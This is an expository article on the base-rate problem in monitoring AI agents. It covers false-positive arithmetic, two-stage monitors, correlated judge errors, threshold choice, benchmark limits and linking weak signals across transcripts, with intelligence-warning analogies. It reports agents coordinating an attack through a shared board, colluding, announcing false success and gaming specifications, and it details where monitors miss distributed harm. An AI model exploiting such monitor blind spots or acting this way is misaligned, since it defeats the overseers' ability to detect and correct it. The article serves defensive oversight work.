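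Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the monitor's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. Of *N* runs, *Nb* contain misbehavior, and the monitor flags *Nbr* of those. The other *N*(1 − *b*) runs are harmless, and the monitor flags a fraction *f* of them too. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts gives the precision. *N* cancels, which leaves

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

This is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

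Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million runs a month, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor has 90 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The monitor will flag 9 of the harmful runs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand will point to a harmful run. Reading the alerts at five minutes each would take over 800 hours, which is a month of full-time work for five people.

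Perfect recall would add only one real alert, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would remove 9,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million. Before the monitor reads a run, the odds that the run is harmful are one to a million. A flag is strong evidence because it multiplies those odds by *r*/*f*, here 900, but that only raises them to about one to 1,100.

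IT Brief UK reported moderate-severity alerts at OpenAI that imply a false-positive rate at least ten times lower than in this example, but any developer can get a low rate by raising the threshold.

This reasoning entered computing through research on intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users. It would produce about a million log records a day and suffer perhaps two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 would show signs of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 70 percent recall, the share would fall only to 58 percent. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limited a detector's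 usefulness, and doubted that detectors could reach the necessary false-positive rate. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2 percent of alarms would be real, and he expected the site's one security officer to stop caring about the alarms.

He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more records without attracting proportionally more intruders. That prediction fits AI agents less well, because the agents themselves produce the misbehavior. Doubling the runs of the same agent on the same work should roughly double the number of bad runs, which leaves the base rate about the same but still doubles the reviewers' workload.

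Axelsson counted log records, and the choice of unit also matters when monitoring agents. If a monitor scores every action separately and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless actions, a harmless run of 500 actions has about a 39 percent chance of setting off at least one alert (assuming the errors are independent). Out of ten million such runs, the monitor would flag nearly four million. A developer comparing two monitors should check whether their false-positive rates are per action, per message or per run.

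### Filtering twice

Developers can reduce the number of alerts reviewers must read by having a second, more thorough monitor check only what the first one flags. Suppose the second monitor in the example has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first's. It will pass on about 8 of the 9 real alerts and 100 of the 10,000 false ones. Reviewers then have 108 alerts to read, which takes nine hours, and about one in thirteen is real. But total recall drops to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so the monitors miss about two of the ten harmful runs instead of one.

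The second stage can be slow and expensive because it reads only one run in a thousand. False alarms from the first stage use computing time rather than a person's attention, so that stage can flag runs on weaker evidence. If a looser first threshold gave 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, total recall would recover to 89 percent, but 1,000 false alerts would reach people.

Google and Anthropic have both built two-stage filters for dangerous requests from users. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, paired an activation probe with a language model. The probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and the language model decides the rest. With the language model reading about 8 percent of cases, the pair made fewer errors than either did alone. Such a pair could still beat the language model at roughly a fiftieth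 of its cost. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an Anthropic design in which a small classifier sent about 10 percent of traffic to one three times its size. A later version, which also used probes, flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic, down from 0.38 percent for an older system. Out of ten million conversations, that is 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. That number is tolerable there because a flag blocks an answer without anyone reading it, but it would be too many for a review team.

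### When both stages make the same mistakes

The nine-hour figure assumes that the two monitors make false alarms independently, but the harmless runs that a monitor wrongly flags are not a random sample. For example, a security engineer testing an exploit with permission will look alarming to almost any reader of the transcript, so a second monitor may well flag the run for the same reason as the first.

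*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI judges err together. Each judge chose the better response in a series of pairs, and a choice counted as an error if it disagreed with the reference label. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had an average error correlation *ρ* of 0.21. By the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were individually much more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and by the same formula were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which good judges would all contradict.

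The multiple of 7.7 is only a rough guide, because choosing between two responses differs from monitoring agents. Applying it to the example gives the third row below.

| Second stage | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 834 |
| Independent mistakes | 8 | 100 | 7.5% | 9 |
| Repeats false alarms at 7.7 times the independent rate | 8 | 770 | 1% | 65 |
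| Repeats every mistake | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 834 |

In the last row, the second stage only adds to the computing bill. Recall stays at 90 percent there because the second monitor catches every harmful run that the first one caught. Shared misses are a problem in a different arrangement, where both monitors read every run and people investigate whatever either one flags. That pair would catch 99 percent of harmful runs if the monitors' misses were independent, but only 90 percent if they were identical. In the second case, the developer would have paid for a second monitor that caught no additional harmful runs, while believing that it added protection.

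Buying the second monitor from another company may do little to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models, and the effect of accuracy may now dominate. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated about as strongly across companies (0.42) as among Google's own models (0.40). The correlation between frontier and weaker open-weight judges was only 0.07. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialized decision models made errors on the same cases, so chaining them gained little.

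Some false alarms occur because the record is incomplete, which puts any reader of the same record at a disadvantage. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a two-pass analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions. The first pass reported 29,896 episodes in which the agent had failed the developer, and a second AI pass kept only 54 percent of them. When the researchers checked 100 first-pass reports by hand, they found that the model had often classified something as the agent's failure when that judgment depended on files or tool calls missing from the log. A second model can flag thin evidence, but it can't supply the missing files. A check against telemetry is more likely to be independent, because there is no particular reason for a network log to be misleading on the same runs as a transcript.

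A developer can also measure the overlap in its own pipeline by giving the second stage a few hundred first-stage alerts that people have confirmed as false. The nine-hour estimate is about right if the second stage flags 1 percent of them, but if it flags 40 percent, it is mostly repeating the first stage.

### What a miss costs and what a false alarm costs

So far the threshold has been a given, but decision theory offers a rule for choosing it. Let *p* be the probability that a particular run is harmful. Leaving it unflagged costs *p* × *C*_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. Flagging is cheaper when

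*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

If a false alarm costs $10 (five minutes of a skilled reviewer's time) and a miss costs $1 million (something like a wiped customer database), the threshold is about one in 100,000. Each single-stage alert in the example has about one chance in 1,100 of being real, so all 10,009 are worth reading. Reading them costs about $100,000 and prevents up to $9 million of harm.

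Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall to 99 percent and the false-positive rate to 0.5 percent. The extra 40,000 alerts would include 0.9 harmful runs on average, or one in about 44,000. That is still well above the cutoff of one in 100,000, so by the same rule the developer should read those alerts too. Review would then take more than 4,000 hours a month, or about 26 full-time people. If a miss costs $10 million, the cutoff falls to one in a million, which is the base rate, so even a randomly chosen run that no monitor had checked would be worth reading.

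The rule goes wrong because it values review time at the reviewer's wage, which assumes the developer can hire as many reviewers as it needs at that wage. A team with 500 hours a month can read only 6,000 alerts at five minutes each, so opening one means leaving another unread. The real loss from a false alarm is the harm that the reviewer would have caught in those five minutes. The formula can also be run backwards to find what cost of a miss a threshold implies. A team that opens only alerts with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real is acting as if a miss cost about 1,000 times as much as a $10 false alarm, or $10,000, a figure few managers would endorse in writing.

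*C*_miss should also include only the harm that review can still prevent. If the monitor reports after the run has ended and the database is gone, reading the alert may prevent a tenth of the loss by stopping a repeat. *C*_miss is then $100,000, and the threshold rises to one in 10,000.

The expected cost per run is *b*(1 − *r*)*C*_miss + (1 − *b*)*f* *C*_false, where *b* is the base rate of misbehavior, *r* is the fraction of misbehaving runs caught, and *f* is the false-positive rate. The rarer misbehavior is, the less weight the miss rate gets. If one run in a million misbehaves and a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the false-positive rate still has about ten times the weight of the miss rate. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms from ordinary traffic. Someone could reasonably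 choose those weights while believing that a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

Because the harm from each kind of error is hard to estimate, researchers often fix one error rate and accept the resulting rate of the other. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) gives a method for setting a threshold that guarantees a limit on missed detections, and shows that a strict limit leads to a high false-alarm rate. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which studies approving the actions of security-testing agents before they run, recommends two settings. One keeps recall high at low cost, and the other raises recall as far as possible before precision drops sharply. The paper leaves the choice to the people who have to handle the approval requests.

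### Rationing the reviewers' time

When review hours are fixed, it makes sense to start with the alerts that have the most preventable harm per minute of review. Severity tiers are a crude way to do this, since they in effect use a different *C*_miss for different runs. If an agent could do at most $1,000 of damage, a $10 review is justified when the chance of misbehavior is about 1 percent. If it could do $10 million of damage, a one-in-a-million chance is enough. Basing the tier partly on the agent's permissions, which the developer can look up, is safer than relying only on the monitor's severity rating, because a monitor that misreads a run will probably misjudge its severity too.

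The team with 500 hours and 10,000 single-stage alerts could spend 250 hours on the 1,000 alerts from agents with dangerous permissions, at fifteen minutes each. It could spend another 200 hours reading a random 2,400 of the other 9,000 alerts, at five minutes each. It could use the last 50 hours to check 600 runs, drawn at random from those the monitor never flagged, for misbehavior the monitor missed.

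If reviewers open only the highest-scoring alerts in the lower tier, they learn nothing about the others. Random selection lets them estimate how many real cases the whole tier contains. If they find 3 in a random 2,400 alerts, they can estimate that there are about 11 in all 9,000 and decide whether the tier deserves more time. A reasonable compromise is to spend most of the reviews on the highest-scoring alerts and keep a few hundred for random picks.

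When misbehavior is rare, how well a monitor ranks runs for review matters more than its average accuracy, and the strongest model doesn't always rank them best. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied runs in which an agent announced success although the task had failed. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these runs as the best AI judge did. The classifiers had some advantage because they were trained for the tasks in question, but developers know which tasks their agents do and can train classifiers for them too.

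Security staff can read an alert, drop it, or wait before acting on it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies for how long to wait, given that acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Waiting works well while an intruder is still looking around, but less well when an agent's next command could be irreversible.

### Why benchmark rates don't carry over

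These calculations need values for *r* and *f*, which are easiest to find in a benchmark. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) describes one built specifically for monitors. It has 1,505 pairs of samples, each with one misbehaving and one harmless response to a task, and covers three kinds of misbehavior. Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code. For sycophancy and bias, the researchers added a misleading hint to a question, such as a user's confident wrong answer, and kept only cases in which a model answered correctly without the hint but switched when given it. Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how the work will be judged, for example when a system accepts the model's unverified claim that its tests passed. Two reviewers had to agree on each specification gaming case.

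The researchers tested 22 models as monitors. The table gives the miss rate (100 percent minus recall) and then the false-positive rate, both in percent, for four of the models when they were asked for a plain yes or no.

| Monitor | Safety and permission violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 49 / 29 | 29 / 25 | 18 / 50 | 36 / 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 / 47 | 33 / 21 | 10 / 65 | 17 / 41 |
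| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 / 40 | 24 / 18 | 21 / 55 | 15 / 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 / 52 | 49 / 14 | 38 / 47 | 30 / 39 |

A monitor's overall miss rate can be far from its miss rate on a particular kind of misbehavior. DeepSeek-V3 missed 17 percent of cases overall, but almost no safety violations and a third of the sycophancy cases. Changing the prompt mostly reduced one type of error but increased the other. Requiring the monitor to quote evidence cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's misses from 15 to 7 percent but raised its false alarms from 36 to 58 percent. Qwen3-14B improved on both counts, but it was the exception among these four. Training didn't solve the problem either. A small model that Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code caught all of it with few false alarms, but missed 86 percent of specification gaming in code.

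Because half the benchmark's samples are misbehavior, Gemini 2.5 Flash reaches 70 percent precision on it. At the same error rates, ten million runs with ten harmful ones would produce 3.6 million alerts, of which eight or nine would be real. A balanced benchmark is an efficient way to compare monitors because it doesn't require testing them on millions of ordinary runs, but its precision figure doesn't apply when misbehavior is rarer.

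These were cheap models, and most are now old. Newer monitors do better on some tests, though not reliably. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026) tested whether monitors could tell which of an agent's decisions a user should hear about. On one set of 100 samples, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90 percent of the decisions it should have flagged and 88 percent of those it shouldn't have, which is barely better than flagging at random. On another set, the figures were 64 and 28 percent.

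The same month, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reported much stronger results for monitors that judged what an agent did instead of how harmful the conversation sounded. One monitor caught 94 percent of harmful runs in one class of misuse and nearly all in another. The paper reported recall at a fixed false-positive rate because some common summary scores shift with the proportion of harmful samples. That rate was 10 percent, however, which would produce about a million false alerts from ten million runs.

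*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors that see only the steps before an agent's first openly unethical action and must predict whether one is coming. The researchers recalculated precision at a more realistic base rate, with 8 percent of runs bad. None of the seven models in that comparison had both a miss rate of 25 percent or less and a precision of at least 70 percent. GPT-5.4 reached 100 percent precision but missed 31 percent of the bad runs. The 8 percent figure comes from studies of malicious user requests, and the researchers acknowledge that it is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. If one run in a million were bad, only about one in 160,000 alerts from Gemma 3 27B would be real, compared with 35 percent at the 8 percent base rate.

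GPT-5.4's perfect precision has a different problem, which is the small sample size. Even if a monitor raises no false alarms in a thousand harmless runs, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.3 percent, which would mean 30,000 false alerts in ten million runs. A benchmark of a few thousand samples can't show whether a monitor would produce more false alerts than one team could review.

The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless run the monitor reads. The harmless samples in AutoMonitor-Bench involve the same temptations as the harmful ones, so ordinary traffic may well be easier to judge, but it can also be much harder. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for agents that act on corrupted memories. Its designers first measured false alarms only in sessions where someone had tampered with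 the memory and the agent had resisted. They then tried it on agents doing a routine task, recalling some context and emailing a status update. It flagged between 25 and 58 percent of these harmless runs because it was in effect flagging any agent that looked something up before sending a message.

A threshold can fail in a new setting even when the monitor still ranks runs fairly well. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested a monitor on another project's agents without adjusting it. The monitor scored a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one about 75 percent of the time. Yet at a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, it caught only 4.8 percent of failures, about as many as flagging 5 percent of runs at random would catch.

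The false-positive rate is easier to measure in deployment than recall, which requires known examples of misbehavior. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so the share that the monitor flags is close to the false-positive rate, and a developer can set the threshold from a week of its own traffic. Intelligence services have seldom been able to measure it as well, because they could not run a proposed warning rule over millions of ordinary days.

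### The base rate of something new

For familiar misbehavior, a developer can estimate the base rate from confirmed cases, as Zhang did for overselling. A new kind has no confirmed cases from which to estimate either its base rate or the monitor's recall. Pramod and colleagues note that no one can list every harmful aim in advance, so any written description of what a monitor should catch is incomplete. Axelsson called his base rates "subjective" and hoped that later measurements would replace them. Such measurements are possible for lapses that happen every day, but not for something that may happen only once.

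When misbehavior is rare, people tend to rely on the fact that no one has seen it happen. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the monitoring would have detected a case. At a base rate of *br*, the chance that *N* runs contain no cases is (1 − *br*)^*N*, which falls below 5 percent once *br* exceeds about 3/*N*. If a monitor with 90 percent recall finds nothing in ten million runs, and reviewers have read its alerts properly, the base rate is probably below one in three million. But if its recall on this unfamiliar behavior is only 1 percent, the same result is compatible with 300 undetected harmful runs.

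The formula also assumes that the next run resembles the earlier ones. As of 6 December 1941, no foreign power had ever attacked Pearl Harbor, but most of that decades-long record was irrelevant. The fleet had been based there only since 1940, and the United States had cut off Japan's oil only that summer, so only the last few months of the record mattered. A developer that releases a new model or gives its agents new permissions likewise starts a new record. Many copies of one model may also face the same incentive to misbehave in the same week, so a long period with no recorded misbehavior can end with several hundred cases at once.

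Since the base rate is uncertain, working out the consequences for a range of values is better than arguing about one. The next table does this for the monitors in the original example, assuming their mistakes are independent.

| Harmful runs in 10 million | Alerts after one stage | Share real | Alerts after two stages | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,001 | 0.009% | 101 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 10,009 | 0.09% | 108 | 7.5% |
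| 100 | 10,090 | 0.9% | 181 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 10,899 | 8% | 910 | 89% |

The number of alerts after one stage hardly depends on the base rate, which makes staffing easier to plan. For the same reason, a developer watching that number could easily miss a tenfold rise in misbehavior. Going from 10 harmful runs to 100 adds 81 alerts to about 10,000, and the count varies randomly by around 100 from month to month. After two stages, the same rise takes the count from 108 to 181, which somebody should notice, provided that both monitors can recognize the new behavior.

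## Combining weak signals from many transcripts

An alert threshold usually applies to one run at a time, so it misses a danger spread across several runs if none of them looks bad enough alone. Suppose an agent saves a database password in a shared file because the next job will need it. Two days later, another team's agent finds the file and copies the password into its notes. A week after that, a third agent uses the password to change records it has no permission to touch. A monitor that reads the three transcripts separately finds a minor security lapse, an ordinary file search and a successful login. Reading them together would show how the third agent got access.

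Pramod and colleagues describe a similar problem when a coordinating agent divides a job among subagents. The parts can add up to harm even if no subagent's transcript contains any, so a monitor that reads the transcripts one by one has the same disadvantage as one that reads a conversation one message at a time. Agents can also organize themselves, as OpenAI agents did when they used a shared message board to coordinate an attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined that attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

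Dividing the monitoring among teams makes this worse. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company with 45 customer service agents in three groups. Each group has its own monitoring system, staff and idea of normal behavior, and nobody compares the groups. A change that affects all 45 agents can then look normal to every team.

### Multiplying the odds

To combine several signals, an analyst multiplies the initial odds that the danger is real by each signal's likelihood ratio *L*. *L* is how many times more likely the signal is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

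odds after *n* signals = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a group of agents is heading for something harmful, and each of five signals is eight times as likely to appear if it is. (Israeli intelligence had five signs before the attack of 7 October 2023, so the number is realistic.) One signal raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 8:9,999, a probability of 0.08 percent. A team that opens only alerts with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real would leave all five unread if they arrived separately. But together, five independent signals multiply the odds by 8⁵, or 32,768, which makes the danger more likely than not.

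| Signals seen | Probability if independent | Probability if each signal after the first adds a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 29% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 77% | 1.3% |

The last column shows what can happen when the signals share a cause. Suppose the signals are agents on five projects retrying logins that a server has refused. Each project shows this behavior in 80 percent of dangerous weeks and 10 percent of harmless ones, a factor of eight. In harmless weeks, the usual cause is a fault in the login server, which affects every project. Once one project has shown the behavior in a harmless week, the chance that the next one will too might therefore rise from 10 percent to 40. If the figure for dangerous weeks stays at 80 percent, the second signal multiplies the odds of danger by only two (80/40). If every later signal also doubles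 the odds, it takes twelve signals instead of five to bring the probability above one half.

A wrong judgment about the login server changes the answer sixtyfold. Because nearly all of a developer's traffic is harmless, the developer can measure how signals coincide in harmless work, for example by counting how often refused logins on one project coincide with refused logins on others. It mostly has to guess how the signals would coincide in a real case, since there may be no real cases to count. Dependence between signals can also make a combination stronger evidence than multiplying them suggests, as when two actions are each common in harmless work but hardly ever occur in the same harmless run.

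### What indicator lists can and can't do

Military analysts have accumulated evidence in this way for decades, mostly without the arithmetic. One of their main tools is the indicator list, which sets out what a country would probably do before starting a war. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) traces these lists to about 1948, when US agencies began compiling them for the Soviet Union. Cynthia Grabo worked in US intelligence from 1942 to 1980, mostly on warning, and wrote the original version as a classified textbook in the early 1970s.

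Analysts built the lists partly from logic, since any army has to bring up supplies, alert or move its units and give the order to attack. They added what they knew of the country's military doctrine and what it had done in recent crises. The Soviet preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968 were especially useful, because there was no doubt afterwards that they had been real. Entries were specific, so instead of "mobilization of manpower", a list might have a dozen separate steps to look for.

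Even a major crisis produces only a small fraction of the actions on a list, and collectors notice only some of those, so a blank entry is weak evidence that all is well. On a list of twenty independent items, each with an 8 percent chance of being seen if an attack is coming and a 1 percent chance otherwise, five positive items would give the 77 percent in the table if the blanks were ignored. Each of the fifteen blanks multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.92/0.99, and together they lower the probability to about 52 percent. An analyst who counts only the hits will be too confident that an attack is coming, particularly with a long list.

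The agencies once sorted their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but stopped because the categories were misleading. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, while the preparations to suppress the Hungarian revolt of 1956 took only a few days. An AI monitor designed to look for suspicious steps in a fixed order, or within a fixed number of hours, could fail for the same reason.

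Grabo wrote that "ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning". She put more faith in a chronology, a running record of everything odd, including rumors, with a note on how reliable each item is. Analysts date each item by when it happened, not when they heard about it. They also record their own side's actions, because these may explain the other side's behavior. In the login example, a chronology that included the developer's own server faults would settle the matter quickly.

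A list can also accumulate evidence for the wrong event. In the summer of 1961, indications suggested that East Germany would stem the flow of refugees by closing the border between its own territory and Berlin. On 13 August it closed the line between East and West Berlin instead. By Grabo's account, analysts had studied the evidence carefully, but it did not point to what happened. They also had misplaced confidence that such a plan would leak, because Western intelligence collection in Berlin was thought to be better than anywhere else in the communist world.

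*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) applies something very like an indicator list to people who misuse AI. Experts list the components that a harmful project would need. A language model checks which components the AI's answers supplied in each session, and the system keeps a running inventory for each user. It flags a user who has collected a set fraction of any project's components. In a test with 336 scenarios, the method had 75.0 percent recall, against 44.6 percent for a detector that judged each session alone. Repeats add nothing to the inventory. This is a crude but sensible way to handle dependence, since ten copies of one component are not ten pieces of evidence. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that the method detects only projects whose components somebody has listed in advance.

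*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) shows how much a plausible list of search terms can miss. Murtuza analyzed posts that thousands of AI agents had left on a small German wiki, and first searched for communication between them using words such as "message", "reply" and "contact". This search found 33 of 13,692 page revisions. After reading samples of the agents' writing, Murtuza added words they actually used, including "relay", "cohort" and "timer", and the new search found 4,320 revisions.

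### A model that would have warned Oahu

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) works through the full calculation for Pearl Harbor. The model represents a Navy analyst who, from 27 November 1941, tries to work out where Japan's carriers are going. It divides the Pacific into large triangles and time into half-days. For each triangle and each of six targets, it updates the probability that the carriers are in that triangle and heading for that target.

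The first input is the prior probability of each target, which Blum and Paté-Cornell based on documents of the time. After talks broke down and Japanese task forces were reported to be forming, the probability was about 86 percent for Manila Bay and just under 10 percent for Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is. The model also uses the probability of radio silence in each place, which they set at 80 percent for home waters and the open ocean, 50 percent near most targets, and 20 percent near Japan's Pacific island territories, where ships normally transmitted a lot. The last inputs are the costs of an attack and of an alert, and the time needed to respond, which was two days for Oahu.

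A broken receiver could explain ten days of silence, so the silence may not amount to twenty separate signals. The model therefore includes the reliability of the two American listening stations, initially 70 and 90 percent, and updates these estimates as reports come in. If neither station works, the analyst can learn nothing from silence. More generally, Blum and Paté-Cornell treat sources that depend on one another as a single source. This avoids double counting but requires the analyst to know which sources are dependent.

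As the silence continued, an attack on Manila became less likely and one on distant Oahu more likely. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an alert for Oahu is worth issuing on 2 December, five days before the attack. The chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was then too small to show on their graph, and even on 6 December it was only 2.5 percent. The alert was still worthwhile because they assumed that an unwarned strike on Oahu would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war, arguing that the prospect of an unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security.

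The date of 2 December deserves less weight than the reasoning. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American commanders had compared these consequences, so they relied on their own "sense of history", and the date is very sensitive to the numbers they chose. They also assumed that an attack would come eventually, so in their model an alert can be premature but never false. That assumption was fair for Japan in late November 1941 but would be a poor one for AI monitoring, where most suspicions prove unfounded.

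The model also assumes a single decision maker, although the Army and Navy had separate commands. It needs some 14,000 probability assessments, though a computer can fill in most of them by rule. More seriously, it can warn only of crises that someone has already imagined. The Army study from which Blum and Paté-Cornell took Japan's likely objectives did not mention Hawaii. They added Oahu because other papers warned that Japan might act "unpredictably", which they read as a euphemism for attacking the Pacific Fleet. Without that addition, Oahu's prior would have been zero, and evidence such as radio silence could not have raised it. The model also does not show when a prior is wrong.

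### Linking alerts and scoring groups

A pipeline can combine signals only if it still has the early ones when the later ones arrive. Many systems act on the scores above the threshold and discard the rest, so they lose the weak signals they would need to combine. Keeping them takes little storage. A record of each run's score, time, agent and resources might take a kilobyte, so a month of ten million runs would need about ten gigabytes.

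The records then need to be linked by agent, shared resource and time. Linking by agent means grouping runs that share a parent agent, user or task, because grouping by model alone would join nearly everything. A shared resource, such as the password file that passed between three teams, can connect agents that have nothing else in common. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a graph that connects the steps of an agent's run through the files, packages and outside resources they involve, so that a monitor doesn't have to reconstruct the chain from a long transcript. The same kind of graph could connect different runs. The lesson from Grabo's chronologies is to record when an action happened rather than when the monitor scored it, and to put outages and changes to agents' instructions on the same timeline.

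In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that links transcripts by their content. It scores each transcript for suspicion as usual, then converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and clusters it with similar transcripts from other accounts. Each cluster keeps its suspicious transcripts, including those with only moderate scores. When the sum of a cluster's highest few scores passes a separate cluster threshold, a language model reads those transcripts together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project.

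Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying odds only if each score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. An ordinary suspicion score from 0 to 1 is not, so the threshold for a cluster has to come from testing. Brown and colleagues tuned theirs on separate data. Adding only the top few scores keeps hundreds of trivial scores in a large cluster from setting off an alert.

With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8 percent of distributed misuse campaigns while wrongly refusing 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one transcript at a time caught 55 percent at the same false-positive rate. The advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew, and real traffic contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. In ten million harmless conversations, a 1.47 percent rate would produce 147,000 false alarms. Both monitors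 ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and cheap model, so a current one would probably catch more campaigns and wrongly refuse fewer conversations.

Developers can look for patterns across runs even when no single run seems suspicious. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests separate overseer agents modeled on the teams that watch financial markets. These agents would track outcomes such as prices, bids or resource use, and look for suspiciously stable coordination. All these methods are limited to what one operator can see. When agents from many organizations deal with one another directly, no central platform collects the records, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes monitoring at that scale as an open coordination problem.

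### Finding patterns that aren't there

Linking alerts turns up coincidences, and these multiply quickly because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of alerts. A thousand low-level alerts make about 500,000 pairs. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 involves the same unusual file in the same hour, the system will find 50 meaningless links. At the same rate, ten thousand alerts make about 50 million pairs and 5,000 meaningless links.

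Murtuza's study of the wiki shows how convincing such a pattern can look. To test for coordination, Murtuza took pairs of edits made to the same page within a day, counted the pairs that came from two different agents, and compared the count with what randomly shuffling the agents' names would produce. The first result seemed highly significant, with a probability of about 1 in 2,000 of arising by chance. But the program had already removed every pair in which both edits came from the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs involved different agents, and shuffling could only lower the count. Murtuza noticed the error because the number of different-agent pairs was identical to the total number of pairs.

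The corrected test gave the opposite result, with edits by the same agent bunched together more than chance would predict. Yet the agents' messages show that many of them were coordinating. A developer that relied on the statistic would first have been alarmed by a flawed test, and then perhaps wrongly reassured by the corrected one.

Busy resources cause much of the trouble. Adding eight heavily edited pages to Murtuza's analysis increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. In a company, a popular code library or a shared test folder would do the same, so an alert system should give more weight to a link through a file that three agents have opened than to one that 3,000 have. It shouldn't ignore busy resources altogether, though. One of the eight pages was almost certainly the wiki's front page, which the agents had repeatedly vandalized, so Murtuza left it out of the pair counts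 but kept it in the rest of the analysis. An early filter that dropped agents with few edits also mistakenly hid many of the agents that had appeared briefly to restore deleted pages.

Critics of indicator analysis have long complained that it treats every anomaly as ominous and connected to all the others. Grabo replied that once a crisis is over, people nearly always judge more of the information to have been relevant than they did at the time. This is probably true, but it is a weak defense because it considers only periods that ended in a crisis, and nobody goes back through the uneventful ones to count the strange reports that led nowhere.

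AI developers can do that count by running the linking system on months of ordinary traffic, checking how many clusters each threshold would flag, and having people read a sample. If a cluster takes an hour to review and the team can spare 50 hours a month, the threshold has to be high enough to flag only about 50 clusters a month. Shuffling the times or agents' names in the same records gives a rough estimate of how many of those clusters would arise by chance, as long as heavily used resources stay heavily used in the shuffled records.

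Old signals also need to count for less. In an early version of Brown and colleagues' monitor, ambiguous items that lingered in clusters caused many false alarms. An inventory whose entries never expire has a similar weakness. Suppose a monitor wrongly records each of five components in one harmless session out of a thousand, independently of the others. After 1,000 sessions, a harmless user has about a 74 percent chance of having at least three of the five on record. Letting entries expire after a month would prevent most of this, but the monitor would also miss any real project that took longer.

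## Reviewing alerts: how true warnings are explained away

Most alerts that reach a reviewer are false, so reviewers get used to looking for an innocent explanation and nearly always find one. A true warning usually has one too. On the night before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli officers noticed five warning signs and had fairly sensible reasons not to worry about them.

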